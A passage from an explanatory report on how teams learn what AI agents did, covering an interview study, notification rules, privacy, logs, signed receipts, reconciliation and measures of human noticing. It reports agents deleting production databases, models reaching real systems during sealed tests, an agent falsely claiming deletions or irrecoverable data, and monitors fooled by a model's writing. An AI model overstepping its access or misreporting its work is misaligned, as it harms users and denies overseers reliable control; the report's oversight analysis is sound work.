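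In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams, including 11 software engineers, for an average of 45 minutes. They deliberately included people who liked the agent and people who didn't. Participants had used it for anything from a week to five months. The interviewers had not helped build the agent, although its developers are among the paper's authors.

Some of the agent's best results involved information people had missed. When one team's technical lead asked for a good design document, the agent found one that a participant had sent a month earlier but that had got lost in the chat. The lead approved it. Another participant said the agent had found a bug in a way that probably no human would have tried. In a channel with 1,500 members, it politely suggested that two people who were dominating the conversation move to a side thread.

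The same reach also caused trouble. Participants described documents as "polluted". The agent treated every file in a shared folder as current, so it often mistook differences between drafts for contradictions and left comments about them. One team came in to notifications about a series of these comments, which a participant said "stole time away from a lot of developers that morning". The agent also turned casual brainstorming into documents that nobody opened, and tagged one team's vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. When someone asked a participant how a poster was going, the agent posted a link to the unfinished version because the file was in the team's folder.

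In Benford and Fahlen's terms, the agent projected its own activity (its "nimbus") too far when it tagged the vice-president. With the poster, it extended the participant's nimbus without asking. The participant had put the file where colleagues could open it but hadn't meant to draw their attention to it.

The agent could also make people notice less. One participant described asking for help in a group chat, where colleagues stayed quiet after the agent reacted because they assumed someone was handling it. "But really it's the agent and they're not helping me at all", said the participant, who called this a "bystander effect". A team might reduce it by making an agent's acknowledgement look different from a colleague's offer to help.

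Several people felt they had less control over spaces they used to regard as theirs. One said the agent felt like "big brother". Another felt the need to be "super positive all the time" because the agent sent people private messages about their tone. Some moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to chats without the agent. When the agent made a series of mistaken edits in a shared document, the software had no easy way to isolate and reverse them.

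The teams had three controls: an administrator chose which folders the agent could read by default, people could add the tag #NoAgent to keep it from reading a message, document or bug, and it could send private messages only to people on an approved list. One participant still didn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to private messages, so a setting that one administrator chooses may not feel like consent to everyone else.

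All of this comes from people's own accounts at one technology company. Qadri and colleagues didn't measure how the teams' behaviour changed, so they couldn't check one participant's suspicion that the team was using its chat less. The interviews are good evidence that these problems happen, but not of how often.

### Ownership, subscription, dependency and severity

Team Agent often had the right information but gave it to the wrong people. A team could choose the recipients by any of four rules, which would select different people to hear about the new price in Ben's spreadsheet.

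| Rule | Who hears about the new price | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership: tell whoever is responsible for the file | Ben | Carla hears nothing, and some files have no clear owner |
| Subscription: tell people who chose to follow the file | Ben, if he follows it | Carla doesn't know that she should follow it |
| Dependency: tell people whose work uses the file | Ana, and also Carla if there is a record of the link | It misses copied figures, and a change to a widely used file alerts everyone |
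| Severity: tell people when a change is serious enough | Nobody in particular, unless another rule supplies the names | A wrong score hides an important change |

Subscription gives readers the most control over what they hear about. *DASHboards* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2014) describes DASH, a tool built because developers were getting more email about changes than they could sort through. Developers mark the issues that interest them, and DASH shows progress on those issues and reports changes as they happen. This suits people who know what affects their work, but an agent can edit a file that a colleague never had reason to think was important.

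Code dependencies are a better way to find those colleagues. *Tesseract*, a paper on a tool for exploring the links between developers and code, cites research showing that development is more efficient when people's communication follows the dependencies in the code they are changing. This supports putting Ben in touch with Carla, but the research is about people communicating with each other, so it doesn't show that an automatic notice would work as well.

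None of this research compares the four rules. Ownership seems the best rule to start with, because it gives each change at least one reader who is likely to understand it. Dependency can then add people who wouldn't have thought to subscribe, and subscription lets individuals follow more or less. Severity is better for deciding how prominent a notice should be than for choosing who gets it. Ben would get the full diff, while Carla would get one line saying that the price on her page is out of date. If a notice requires action, it should name the person expected to take it, or the bystander effect could return.

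The agent's log can help when nobody has recorded the links. If the agent searched the project folder for the old price, the results list the documents that contain it, including Carla's page and any files the agent did not change. Software could use that list to notify the documents' owners.

A team could also keep a contribution out of the shared record until somebody accepts it. In *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work*, Guan and Rieh (2026) propose a workspace where each contribution arrives as a candidate, with its author and evidence attached, and colleagues can revise or reject it. They haven't tested the concept with users. Like a rule requiring Ben's approval, this approach would suit the price spreadsheet, but people would probably approve routine edits without reading them.

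### What a feed reveals about the person behind the agent

A detailed feed of an agent's work could also show when Ana starts work, how she words her requests, how often she has to correct them, and which jobs she no longer does herself. Ben needs to know that his price has changed, but not that Ana asked for the change at eleven at night and needed four attempts to explain it.

People can infer a lot about their colleagues from little information. In *Portholes*, Dourish and Bly (1992) describe a system that showed small still images of offices and common areas at two research centres, in England and California, and updated them every few minutes. Colleagues in England noticed that a man in California was spending many late nights in his office, and became well aware of how his dissertation was progressing. The 22 users seem to have enjoyed this contact, and some had asked to join. They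 might have felt differently if a manager had used the images to judge their work.

*Techniques for Addressing Fundamental Privacy and Disruption Tradeoffs in Awareness Support Systems* (Hudson and Smith, 1996) describes two connected trade-offs. Sharing more information from someone's work area lets colleagues know more about what that person is doing, but increases the threat to that person's privacy. Colleagues can also become more aware as they receive more information, but it may disrupt their own work more. A detailed feed of what Ana's agents do would reduce her privacy and give Ben more to read, so a shorter one could help them both.

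One common safeguard is reciprocity: if someone can see you, you can also see them. Hudson and Smith thought its use was limited. It makes every space public, and in some systems glancing around would change what appears on a row of colleagues' screens. Reciprocity would let Ana see that her manager had opened her agent's log, but it wouldn't prevent the manager from opening it.

Hudson and Smith preferred to send less information. For people working at home, they replaced live video with a photograph of the empty room, which the software darkened wherever something had recently moved. Colleagues could tell that someone was at the desk without seeing them. The sender's own computer compared the video frames and transmitted only the positions of the squares that had changed. An outstretched arm still produced a roughly arm-shaped patch, which revealed more than they wanted. They also turned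 speech into a murmur that revealed who was talking but not the words. Their evidence was informal, mainly their own experience and a small pilot study of the sound.

A team could treat an agent's log in a similar way. Colleagues would see the file, the change, a short reason and the name of someone to ask, while Ana's requests, failed attempts and exact working times would stay in her own session. Removing these details before the record reaches a shared server would be safer than hiding them on the screen, which may leave them available to an administrator. If Ben needed to find out why the agent had opened his spreadsheet, he could ask Ana for that part of the trajectory. This would be slower, but it would give her some say in what he saw.

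Researchers disagreed about how well such designs can resolve the two trade-offs. Gross and Oemig (2006) described them as still unsolved, while Roecker and Magerkurth (2007) disputed the common assumption that they are fundamental. Compromise is easier with agents than with cameras, because a log can store facts about a file separately from facts about the person who gave the instructions. But some conflict remains, because Ben needs to know whom to ask, and several months of named entries would show how much each person delegates.

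People's reactions also depend on how a system behaves, not only on how much data it collects. According to Qadri and colleagues, Team Agent gathered and stored information much as the company's email and chat systems did, but people felt watched because it took an active part in conversations. If Ana felt the same way about a feed of her agents' work, she might run them from a private session that the feed didn't cover, and Ben would not hear about the new price.

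## How can a team learn what an agent did outside the shared workspace?

Gutwin and Greenberg limited workspace awareness to events inside "the temporal and physical bounds of the task". That limit suited people laying out a page, who changed little beyond the page. An agent can change things outside the workspace with a single tool call. Suppose Ana asks her agent to send the revised proposal to five clients. It emails them, updates the firm's customer database and gives one client access to a shared folder. The proposal and Ben's spreadsheet look the same as before, so a cursor, a diff or a version history would show none of these actions.

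### Five kinds of outside effect

| Outside effect | Does any trace return to the workspace? | Who is likely to see it first? | Can the team undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message sent | A copy in a sent folder, which teammates may not be able to open | The recipient | Rarely. The team can send a correction |
| Record altered | Only if a file in the workspace draws on that record | Whoever next uses the record, such as a colleague in accounts or a customer | Often, if the system keeps old versions or backups |
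| Software deployed | Perhaps an entry in the code project | People using the software | Usually, by deploying the old version, but data that the new version changed may stay changed |
| Purchase made | Usually none | The seller, then whoever pays the card bill | Sometimes, by cancelling or returning the order |
| Permission changed | Usually none | The person who gains or loses access, or an administrator | Yes, but not what someone read in the meantime |

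In most of these cases, someone outside the team sees the effect first. A client who receives two different prices may not know that an agent sent them, and may wait for the firm to explain instead of asking.

Undoing the action also doesn't always undo its consequences. If the agent shares the folder with the wrong client, Ana can remove the client's access in seconds, but the client may already have read another customer's contract. So how soon she finds out matters as much as whether she can undo the action.

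### Who noticed, and how long did it take?

In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live company database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin discovered the deletion himself on the ninth day of the project. The agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he couldn't restore it, but he tried anyway and the restore worked. LatestLY reproduces his posts about the deletion and the recovery, both dated 18 July.

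On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software car rental companies use to manage bookings. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Jeremy Crane, writes that the deletion took nine seconds and that he alerted the hosting company, Railway, within ten minutes. He doesn't say which record showed him that the data was gone. The rental companies found out on Saturday morning, when customers arrived to collect cars and the companies had no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered the data and published its account four days after the incident, according to Information Age.

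The delays were much longer in a case that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had reached the real systems of three organisations during tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. In the most serious incident, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a harmful software package was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

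Anthropic found the incidents in its own records of the test runs. It began looking on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and had identified all three by the next day. The earliest was from April. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

That search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August, about seven months later, in transcripts that the first search hadn't covered. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

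These cases became public because they were severe, so they can't show how long people usually take to notice an outside effect. They do show that a team can have a record without knowing what is in it. Anthropic had the evidence of the January incident all along, whereas Crane knew about his missing database within minutes.

### Giving the agent its own identity

If an agent uses Ana's account, the customer database will show her name beside its changes. The remedy is to give the agent an identity of its own and connect it to the person who approved its work. A September 2026 draft standard, the AI Identity Management System (AIMS), describes one way to do this. It comes from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, applies it to an agent that sends email, and the process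 works roughly like this:

1. The firm registers the agent under its own name with an authorisation server, which issues permissions.
2. Ana signs in to that server and approves a grant, such as permission to send one file to five named addresses.
3. The server issues a signed token that carries the grant.
4. The agent presents the token when it makes a request. The receiving service checks the token and can record both the agent and the grant.

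A separate identity for the agent helps only if the receiving service records it. In Zhao's hypothetical example, all of a firm's outgoing email passes through a server called a mail gateway. The gateway's records show four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log lists only three. People also use that account, so one of them could have sent the fourth email, and the gateway didn't record which program sent it. Unless another record identifies the sender, the team can't tell whether the agent sent that email without logging it.

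The access a token grants also has to be narrow. The PocketOS agent found a token that Crane had created to manage web addresses, which turned out to allow deletion too. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, but this one covered the whole account. Crane had complained that Railway offered no such limits. Abdelwahab acknowledges that this choice wasn't obvious when creating a token.

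An approval button in a chat window doesn't replace a grant. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's log shows that someone confirmed an email to a press address, but the authorisation server has no grant for it. The AIMS draft states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The agent's own software recorded the confirmation, so the log entry shows only that the software registered a click under that person's account. A grant on a separate server is better evidence, especially if it names the recipient and the attachment, though neither record shows whether the person understood what they were approving.

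### What the agent's log can and can't settle

A team can detect many false reports from the harness's record of tool calls and responses alone. In a test described in *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro reached its query limit while cleaning up a Gmail account. It reported that it had deleted every eligible thread, although it had deleted nothing. A log of the tool calls would show no deletions.

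But the log records only the service's reply. A service may accept a message and later fail to deliver it, or the connection may drop after the service has acted but before it replies. The harness can also leave things out. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the record.

Its researchers gave records of agents' runs to language models and a panel of people, who could identify what had gone wrong in up to nine out of ten runs. But none of them noticed more than half of the alterations the researchers had made to the records, and the two that were best at identifying faults couldn't tell what a harness had left out. So a record that is good enough for finding an ordinary error can still be poor evidence that nothing else happened.

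Zhao proves a version of this limit. Suppose the firm says that its agent sent no email without approval. Here are two possible mornings:

- The agent sends two approved emails and its log contains both.
- The agent sends the same two emails and an unapproved third, but its log contains only the first two.

The logs from the two mornings are identical, so anyone who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict about both. The firm's statement is true of one morning and false of the other, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Signing the log doesn't help, because the third email has no entry to sign. Linking each entry to a fingerprint of the previous one doesn't help either, because it reveals later edits but not events that the software never logged.

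An auditor needs evidence that covers every email to support the firm's statement, but one email in the gateway's record is enough to disprove it if the agent's log shows that the agent sent it and a complete record of grants contains no approval for it. The proof assumes that the gateway's record is accurate and that the agent's side may leave out actions but never invents them, so it doesn't cover every way a log can be wrong.

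### Receipts from the affected service

A service can do more than keep its own record. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a system called Sello, in which the service that receives an agent's request issues a signed receipt for the agent's owner. For Ana, it would work like this:

1. Her agent's token includes a public key. Anyone can use the key to encrypt a message, but only Ana can decrypt it.
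2. The mail service checks the token, then carries out or refuses the request.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the outcome, and fingerprints of what it received and returned. A fingerprint, or *hash*, is a short code that changes if the content does.
4. It encrypts the receipt with Ana's key and signs it with its own.
5. It publishes the receipt in a public log. Independent witnesses countersign the log, so its operator can't secretly alter old entries.
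6. Ana searches the log for her token's reference, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

An agent that falsified its own log couldn't forge these receipts, because it wouldn't have the mail service's signing key. But Ana could still get an incomplete set. If the receipt log holds 20 receipts and its operator returns ten, all ten will pass her checks. She also won't get a receipt if the agent uses a service that doesn't issue them, and a dishonest service could sign a false one.

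Adoption is the larger obstacle. Figuera puts it at zero in 2026 and acknowledges that services have little reason to take part. Ana would also have to search a log to find the receipts, so they would help her investigate a problem she already suspected but wouldn't alert her to one she hadn't noticed.

Teams can already get ordinary records from many services, such as card statements, delivery logs and booking confirmations. Crane's customers used payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails to reconstruct missing reservations. Comparing systems also revealed that the payment company Stripe was still billing some newer customers whose accounts were missing from the backup PocketOS had restored.

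### When the message, the log and the outside record disagree

Suppose Ana's agent reports, "Sent the revised proposal to all five clients." But its log contains four successful sends, and the mail gateway delivered six emails.

| Client | Agent's closing message | Agent's log | Mail gateway's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avery | Sent | Accepted | Delivered, with the file Ana approved |
| Birch | Sent | Accepted | Delivered, with last week's file |
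| Cole | Sent | Timed out, then accepted on the second attempt | Delivered twice, with the approved file |
| Dunn | Sent | Rejected | No delivery |
| Elm | Sent | Accepted | Delivered, with the approved file |
| Firth | Not mentioned | No entry | Delivered, with the approved file |

*Reconciliation* means matching the two records and listing the differences. Software could do it as follows:

1. It selects every email that left the agent's account during the run.
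2. It matches entries by a reference number that the agent's software attached to each attempt.
3. It looks for a delivery to match each attempt in the agent's log, which confirms that Dunn received nothing.
4. It looks for an attempt to match each delivery, which reveals the email to Firth.
5. It compares the outcomes and finds that Cole's first email went out even though the agent's log shows a timeout.
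6. It compares each attachment's fingerprint with that of the file Ana approved, and finds the old proposal that went to Birch.

Ana could have found the problem with Dunn from the agent's log, but not the ones with Birch, Cole or Firth. The gateway's record alone wouldn't have been enough either, because she also needed to know which file and which clients she had approved. Birch is the most urgent because that client now has a signed-off proposal at $48,000. Cole has two copies of the right proposal, so the duplicate probably needs no correction.

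The email to Firth remains unexplained. The agent may have sent it without logging it, its software may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. If the gateway recorded which program connected to it, Ana could find out. If the agent could also send email through another provider, she would need that provider's record as well.

Outside records can be misleading too. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway's screen made the backups look unavailable, although the company later recovered the data. A missing entry is weak evidence if the record has gaps. Zhao gives the example of an authorisation server that loses an hour of its log while moving to new storage. Finding no grant from that hour doesn't show that nobody approved the email.

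### Previews and undo periods

A preview would have let Ana catch the old file before it reached Birch. To be useful, it has to show the exact action and stay tied to it:

1. The agent prepares the email without sending it.
2. The software shows Ana the recipient, the text and the attachment.
3. Her approval covers those exact contents.
4. Just before sending, the mail gateway compares the email with what she approved.
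5. If anything differs, the gateway holds the email and the software asks her again.

She could approve all five emails together if the approval listed each recipient and file. Zhao recommends approving a defined batch this way instead of confirming each action in the agent's window.

The fourth step works only if the agent can't bypass it. Railway let customers review a set of proposed changes, discard any they didn't want, and apply the rest. Its dashboard also gave them 48 hours to undo a deletion. But the PocketOS agent sent its request through Railway's API, where deletion was immediate. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) records that the 48-hour period now applies to deletions made through the API too.

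Replit made similar changes after Lemkin's database disappeared. According to Fortune (2025), it separated test databases from live ones, improved its system for restoring data, and began work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything.

An undo period probably protects someone who approves things by habit better than a preview does, because she doesn't have to spot the mistake beforehand. But she has to learn about the action before the period ends. If an agent deletes a database at six on Friday evening, a 48-hour undo period expires on Sunday evening, before Ana returns to work.

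### Alerts from the affected system

An alert from the affected system could reach Ana in time. The customer database, for example, could follow these steps whenever an agent deletes records:

1. It recognises the deletion as an action that requires an alert.
2. It keeps a recoverable copy.
3. It notifies a named person, giving the agent's identity, the number of records and the deadline for restoring them.
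4. It notifies someone else if nobody responds.

The alert should go through a channel the agent can't control. If the agent also sorts Ana's inbox, it might archive the alert before she sees it. The team's usual rules about ownership and dependency can determine which teammates to tell.

Outside systems sometimes detect a problem before the agent's operator does. In Anthropic's case, the package registry automatically removed the harmful package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the incident only in its July review, and the removal didn't lead it there. A service that blocks an agent's action therefore also needs to notify the agent's owner.

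Anthropic later tested whether its own monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another set, which checks the model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the incident with the package because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this as true. Anthropic also said that its July account had claimed too much about what the models believed, because it relied on what they had written. An alert based on an actual deletion or delivery doesn't depend on what the model writes.

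### Current standards and products

Most current standards focus on making records available. The AIMS draft, which may still change, requires audit records that reveal tampering, with at least seven fields, including the requested action. According to Zhao, those fields don't include details such as the recipient. A log that met the minimum could therefore show that Ana's agent had sent an email but not who received it. OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance, asks for those details.

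The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Whether Ana's agent would count as high-risk depends on what the firm uses it for. The Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

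Two standards on AI logging are close to completion. The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) entered its approval stage in late August 2026. A European standard, EN 18229-1, was also awaiting approval in September. According to VDE, a German standards and engineering association, the European draft covers events that the organisation using an AI system should monitor. Monitoring comes closer to awareness than logging alone, but the organisation still has to tell the team what the agent did.

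*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers build the logs and screens where users can inspect what an agent did for them, and that organisations deploying agents set up monitoring and alerts. A firm that buys a product with excellent logs may therefore still need to set up its own monitoring and alerts.

Products have a similar emphasis. Figuera lists Langfuse, LangSmith, Helicone, Braintrust and AgentOps as tools that collect traces from inside the agent's software for its owner to inspect. Pipelock signs records in a separate program, but the agent's operator runs that program too. In May 2026, Pipelock was still only planning to add signing by an independent party. Figuera is promoting a competing design, but the distinction is still useful to a buyer. A trace can help Ana understand why her agent chose an attachment, while the gateway's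 record shows which attachment left the firm.

### Doesn't complete logging cost too much and expose private data?

Reconciliation doesn't require a log with the full text of every prompt, document and email. Such a log would be large, and anyone who broke into it would find the firm's contracts in one place.

Sello's receipts contain fingerprints of the content instead of the content itself, so each receipt takes up 467 bytes whether it covers a long contract or a short message. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time, and checking 100,000 took around 32 seconds. The tests left out the time needed to send receipts to a real public log, but a service could send them after replying to the agent.

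People's time to review the records will probably cost more than storage. When Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts, an automatic scan selected 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, for a Claude model to review. Few teams could read even a small fraction of that many. Reconciliation reduces the reading because it shows people only the mismatches. In the email example, Ana would look at four of the six clients, or at none on a day when everything matched.

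A fingerprint can reveal the entry it hides. Someone who knows that the entry is a price could compute the fingerprint of every likely price until one matched. Sello avoids this by encrypting the fingerprints too. Its receipts still show which service signed them and which token the agent used, so an outsider could count how often a particular agent used that service. Because of the encryption, Ana would also lose access to all her old receipts if she lost her key.

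Zhao recommends keeping an independent record of every kind of consequential action, but storing only the fields needed to check the action and limiting who can see them and for how long. The time limit is hard to choose. Deleting logs after 90 days would protect the people mentioned in them, but it would have destroyed the evidence of Anthropic's January incident before anyone looked for it. One compromise is to delete the full text early and keep the short record of actions for longer.

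For Ana's emails, that short record needs the recipient, the attachment's fingerprint, the time, the outcome, the agent's identity and the grant. The emails' text can stay in the mail system, which has to store it anyway. Ben needs a one-line notice that Birch has received a proposal with the old price, but he doesn't need access to any of the rest.

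## How can noticing be measured?

Sending Ben a notice that a client has the old price doesn't mean he reads it, understands it or acts on it. To find out whether a notice or display works, researchers have to measure what people noticed, and the answer depends heavily on what they count.

### Four stages of noticing

Suppose an agent replaces a price formula in Ben's spreadsheet with a typed number. The price is correct today, but it will no longer update when the supplier's costs change.

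| Stage | A test for Ben | How he could pass it and still fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Has anything changed in the price table? | He thinks the table looks different but can't say how |
| Identifying | Which cell changed, and what was there before? | He sees that the formula has gone but thinks it makes no difference |
| Understanding | What will happen when the supplier raises its prices? | He knows the price will be wrong but assumes Ana is dealing with it |
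| Acting | Has he restored the formula, or asked someone to? | He restores it after a client has received a wrong quote |

In Endsley's account of situation awareness, detecting and identifying count as perception, while understanding covers comprehension and prediction. Action lies outside her definition.

Vision experiments show that people can complete the first stage, detecting a change, without the second, locating it. In *An EEG study of detection without localisation in change blindness*, Scrivener, Malik and colleagues (2019) showed people arrays of coloured squares, and participants could sometimes tell that a colour had changed but not where. In *Attentive and Pre-Attentive Processes in Change Detection and Identification*, people detected and located simple changes almost perfectly even when the researchers misdirected their attention, but identifying the changed item depended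 much more on attention. Researchers have argued about how to explain such results, and a spreadsheet is far more complicated than these displays.

People can also see something without grasping its importance. In a study of airline pilots by Sarter and colleagues, most looked at the display that showed the autopilot's mode but didn't realise the mode was wrong for the situation. Even people who understand a problem may not act on it. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies and found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance. Ben might even fix the formula by accident if he restored last week's copy for another reason.

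Researchers should check that a cue was available before counting a missed change as a person's failure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates whether cues are available from whether people detect them. If a display never marks deleted text and a user misses a deletion, the fault is mostly in the display.

### Pausing the task to ask questions

The best-tested method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which Endsley developed for pilots in flight simulators. Her chapter in Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995) describes the procedure:

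1. The researcher works out what the person needs to know and writes questions about it.
2. The simulator stops at an unpredictable moment and hides its displays.
3. The person answers a random selection of the questions, guessing if necessary.
4. The task resumes.
5. The researcher compares the answers with the simulator's record or an expert's judgement.

The questions have to cover the whole job. If they cover only the display being tested, people learn to watch that display, and what looks like a gain in awareness may only be attention shifted from other parts of the job.

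In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) compared 38 tools and recommended SAGAT as the best current practice. SAGAT detected the difference researchers expected in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 that used it as intended. However, all the evidence for its validity comes from two reviews, and published studies may use better questions than most people would write.

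Stopping people might change what they do. Endsley tested this with six former fighter pilots in 90 simulated missions. The pilots shot down and lost about as many aircraft whether or not they expected or experienced a stop. However, the group was small, and the test measured performance rather than awareness. A question can also direct attention. If a researcher asks Carla whether anyone has deleted a sentence from her page, she will check as soon as she gets the page back.

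Most office work has no simulator to stop, but a short quiz can measure noticing in a similar way. In *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*, a questionnaire appeared on the screens of military staff twice a day during a training exercise. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) instead leaves the displays visible and times each answer. This seems fairer to Ben, who doesn't need to memorise his spreadsheet if he can quickly find out what changed. But people can postpone SPAM's questions until they are less busy, and it detected expected differences in only 64 per cent of studies.

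Collier and Follesø's version of SAGAT for nuclear control rooms is closer to what a team needs, because it tests whether operators notice change. Operators answer questions such as whether the level in a tank has risen, fallen or stayed the same. The scoring covers both missed changes and reports of changes that didn't happen.

### Planted changes, recall and behaviour

Researchers can also plant known changes and count how many of them people report. This measures what people notice without a prompt, if the planted changes resemble real ones and participants don't spend the session hunting for them. A participant's report should also identify the right problem, which Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call a "right-reason hit" in *Beyond Accuracy*. If Ben flags the cell with the missing formula because he dislikes its colour, he has detected a change but hasn't identified the problem.

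In a recall test, the researcher closes the files after the work is done and asks people what changed, preferably in their own words before showing them a list that includes changes nobody made. The results can be misleading because people may forget changes they noticed or infer changes they didn't notice. A later task can test understanding more directly. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) used comprehension questions and then had participants extend code they had written with an AI agent. The researchers also asked whether participants had expected the second task, since people who expect a test may study harder than usual.

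Eye trackers and interaction logs don't interrupt anyone, but they record only where people looked or what they opened. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) showed how misleading these records can be. In the study, 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had supposedly checked the boards. The images were blurred except inside a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so the software recorded which areas they inspected and for how long.

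The robot's marks were correct for the first three quarters of the session, but then it missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five, while those checking after the robot found 3.3, even though both groups inspected similar areas for similar lengths of time. Cymek and colleagues suspect that people working after the robot kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they saw. Similarly, a log might show that Carla had a diff open for two minutes even if she paid little attention to it.

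Time to first response shows whether people act soon enough. It also includes time spent at lunch, finishing other work or deciding what to do, so people who respond slowly may have noticed quickly. The measure is more misleading when it leaves out people who never respond. Suppose nine out of ten people respond to one display, after an average of 30 minutes, and three out of ten respond to another, after an average of 10 minutes. The second display would look three times as fast, even though seven people never responded to it. Reporting how many people responded before a deadline avoids this problem.

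Self-ratings are the easiest measure to collect but the weakest evidence of noticing. Moens and colleagues report that most studies found no significant correlation between people's ratings of their awareness and their scores on SAGAT or SPAM. The ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload, and people may rate their awareness more highly after a task goes well. In the circuit-board experiment, students in both groups gave similar ratings of their effort and performance. ParallelPilot's users rated their own awareness, so their higher scores don't measure how many events they noticed. Ratings are more useful alongside a test, which can identify people who are confident but wrong and therefore unlikely to check again.

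### Why a hit rate isn't enough

Suppose a researcher gives Ben and Carla 200 changes made by an agent, of which 180 are sound and 20 contain planted errors, and asks them to flag anything wrong.

| | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged (hits) | 16 of 20, or 80% | 12 of 20, or 60% |
| Errors missed | 4 | 8 |
| Sound changes flagged (false alarms) | 54 of 180, or 30% | 9 of 180, or 5% |
| Sound changes left alone | 126 | 171 |

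Ben caught more errors, but counting only hits doesn't show whether he is better at recognising them or flags nearly everything that looks odd. *Signal detection theory* separates these possibilities.

It assumes that every change gives the reviewer some impression of being wrong. Errors usually give a stronger impression than sound changes, but the two overlap. The reviewer draws a line somewhere and flags whatever falls above it. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how far apart errors and sound changes look to the reviewer. The *criterion*, c, shows where the reviewer draws the line. A positive c means a reluctance to flag things, and a negative c means a readiness to do so. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the standard formulas to checking AI's work:

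d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1.

- **Ben:** z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.30) is −0.524, so d′ is 1.366 and c is −0.159.
- **Carla:** z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.05) is −1.645, so d′ is 1.898 and c is 0.696.

On these figures, Carla is better at telling errors from sound changes but needs stronger evidence before she flags a change. If she became suspicious enough to flag 30 per cent of the sound changes, as Ben does, the model predicts she would catch about 18 of the 20 errors. Ben may still be the better reviewer if a missed error would do serious harm, but he raises 45 more false alarms than Carla while catching four more errors.

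Overall accuracy is misleading too. Carla judged 91.5 per cent of the changes correctly and Ben 71 per cent, but someone who flagged nothing would score 90 per cent.

Twenty errors are too few to rank two people with much confidence. The difference in d′ is 0.53, with a standard error of about 0.47, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference in c is much clearer. Small numbers also produce perfect scores, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21. The same correction applies to false alarms.

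Counting only hits would have missed a change in judgement in a study by Chen and colleagues, whose reviewers were five AI models instead of people. The models checked restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, alongside accounts of how another AI had supposedly reached them. The overall hit rate stayed between 99 and 100 per cent however detailed the account was. But the most suspicious model wrongly rejected 58 per cent of correct recommendations when it was given no account, and 96 per cent when it was given the most detailed one.

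### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7 per cent of targets when 50 per cent of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect also occurs among radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

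*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger increases in reluctance, so the average probably overstates the effect. One leading explanation is that people who expect to find nothing demand more evidence before they report a target and stop searching sooner.

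Suppose rarer errors raised Carla's c by half a unit and left her d′ unchanged. She would catch about eight of every 20 errors instead of 12, though she could tell errors from correct changes as well as before.

Many experiments make errors far more common than in ordinary work. In Microsoft's test of a checklist for agents' answers, half the answers were wrong. Hit rates from such experiments shouldn't be applied to a project in which one change in 500 is wrong. The better of two displays in an experiment may not be better when errors are rare, because one of them may work mainly by keeping people suspicious.

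Keeping errors rare makes an experiment large. If only 1 per cent of changes are wrong, a researcher needs 2,000 changes to include 20 errors. A practice round full of errors may also make participants more alert than they would be at work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to improve detection of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, worked, and they also increased false alarms.

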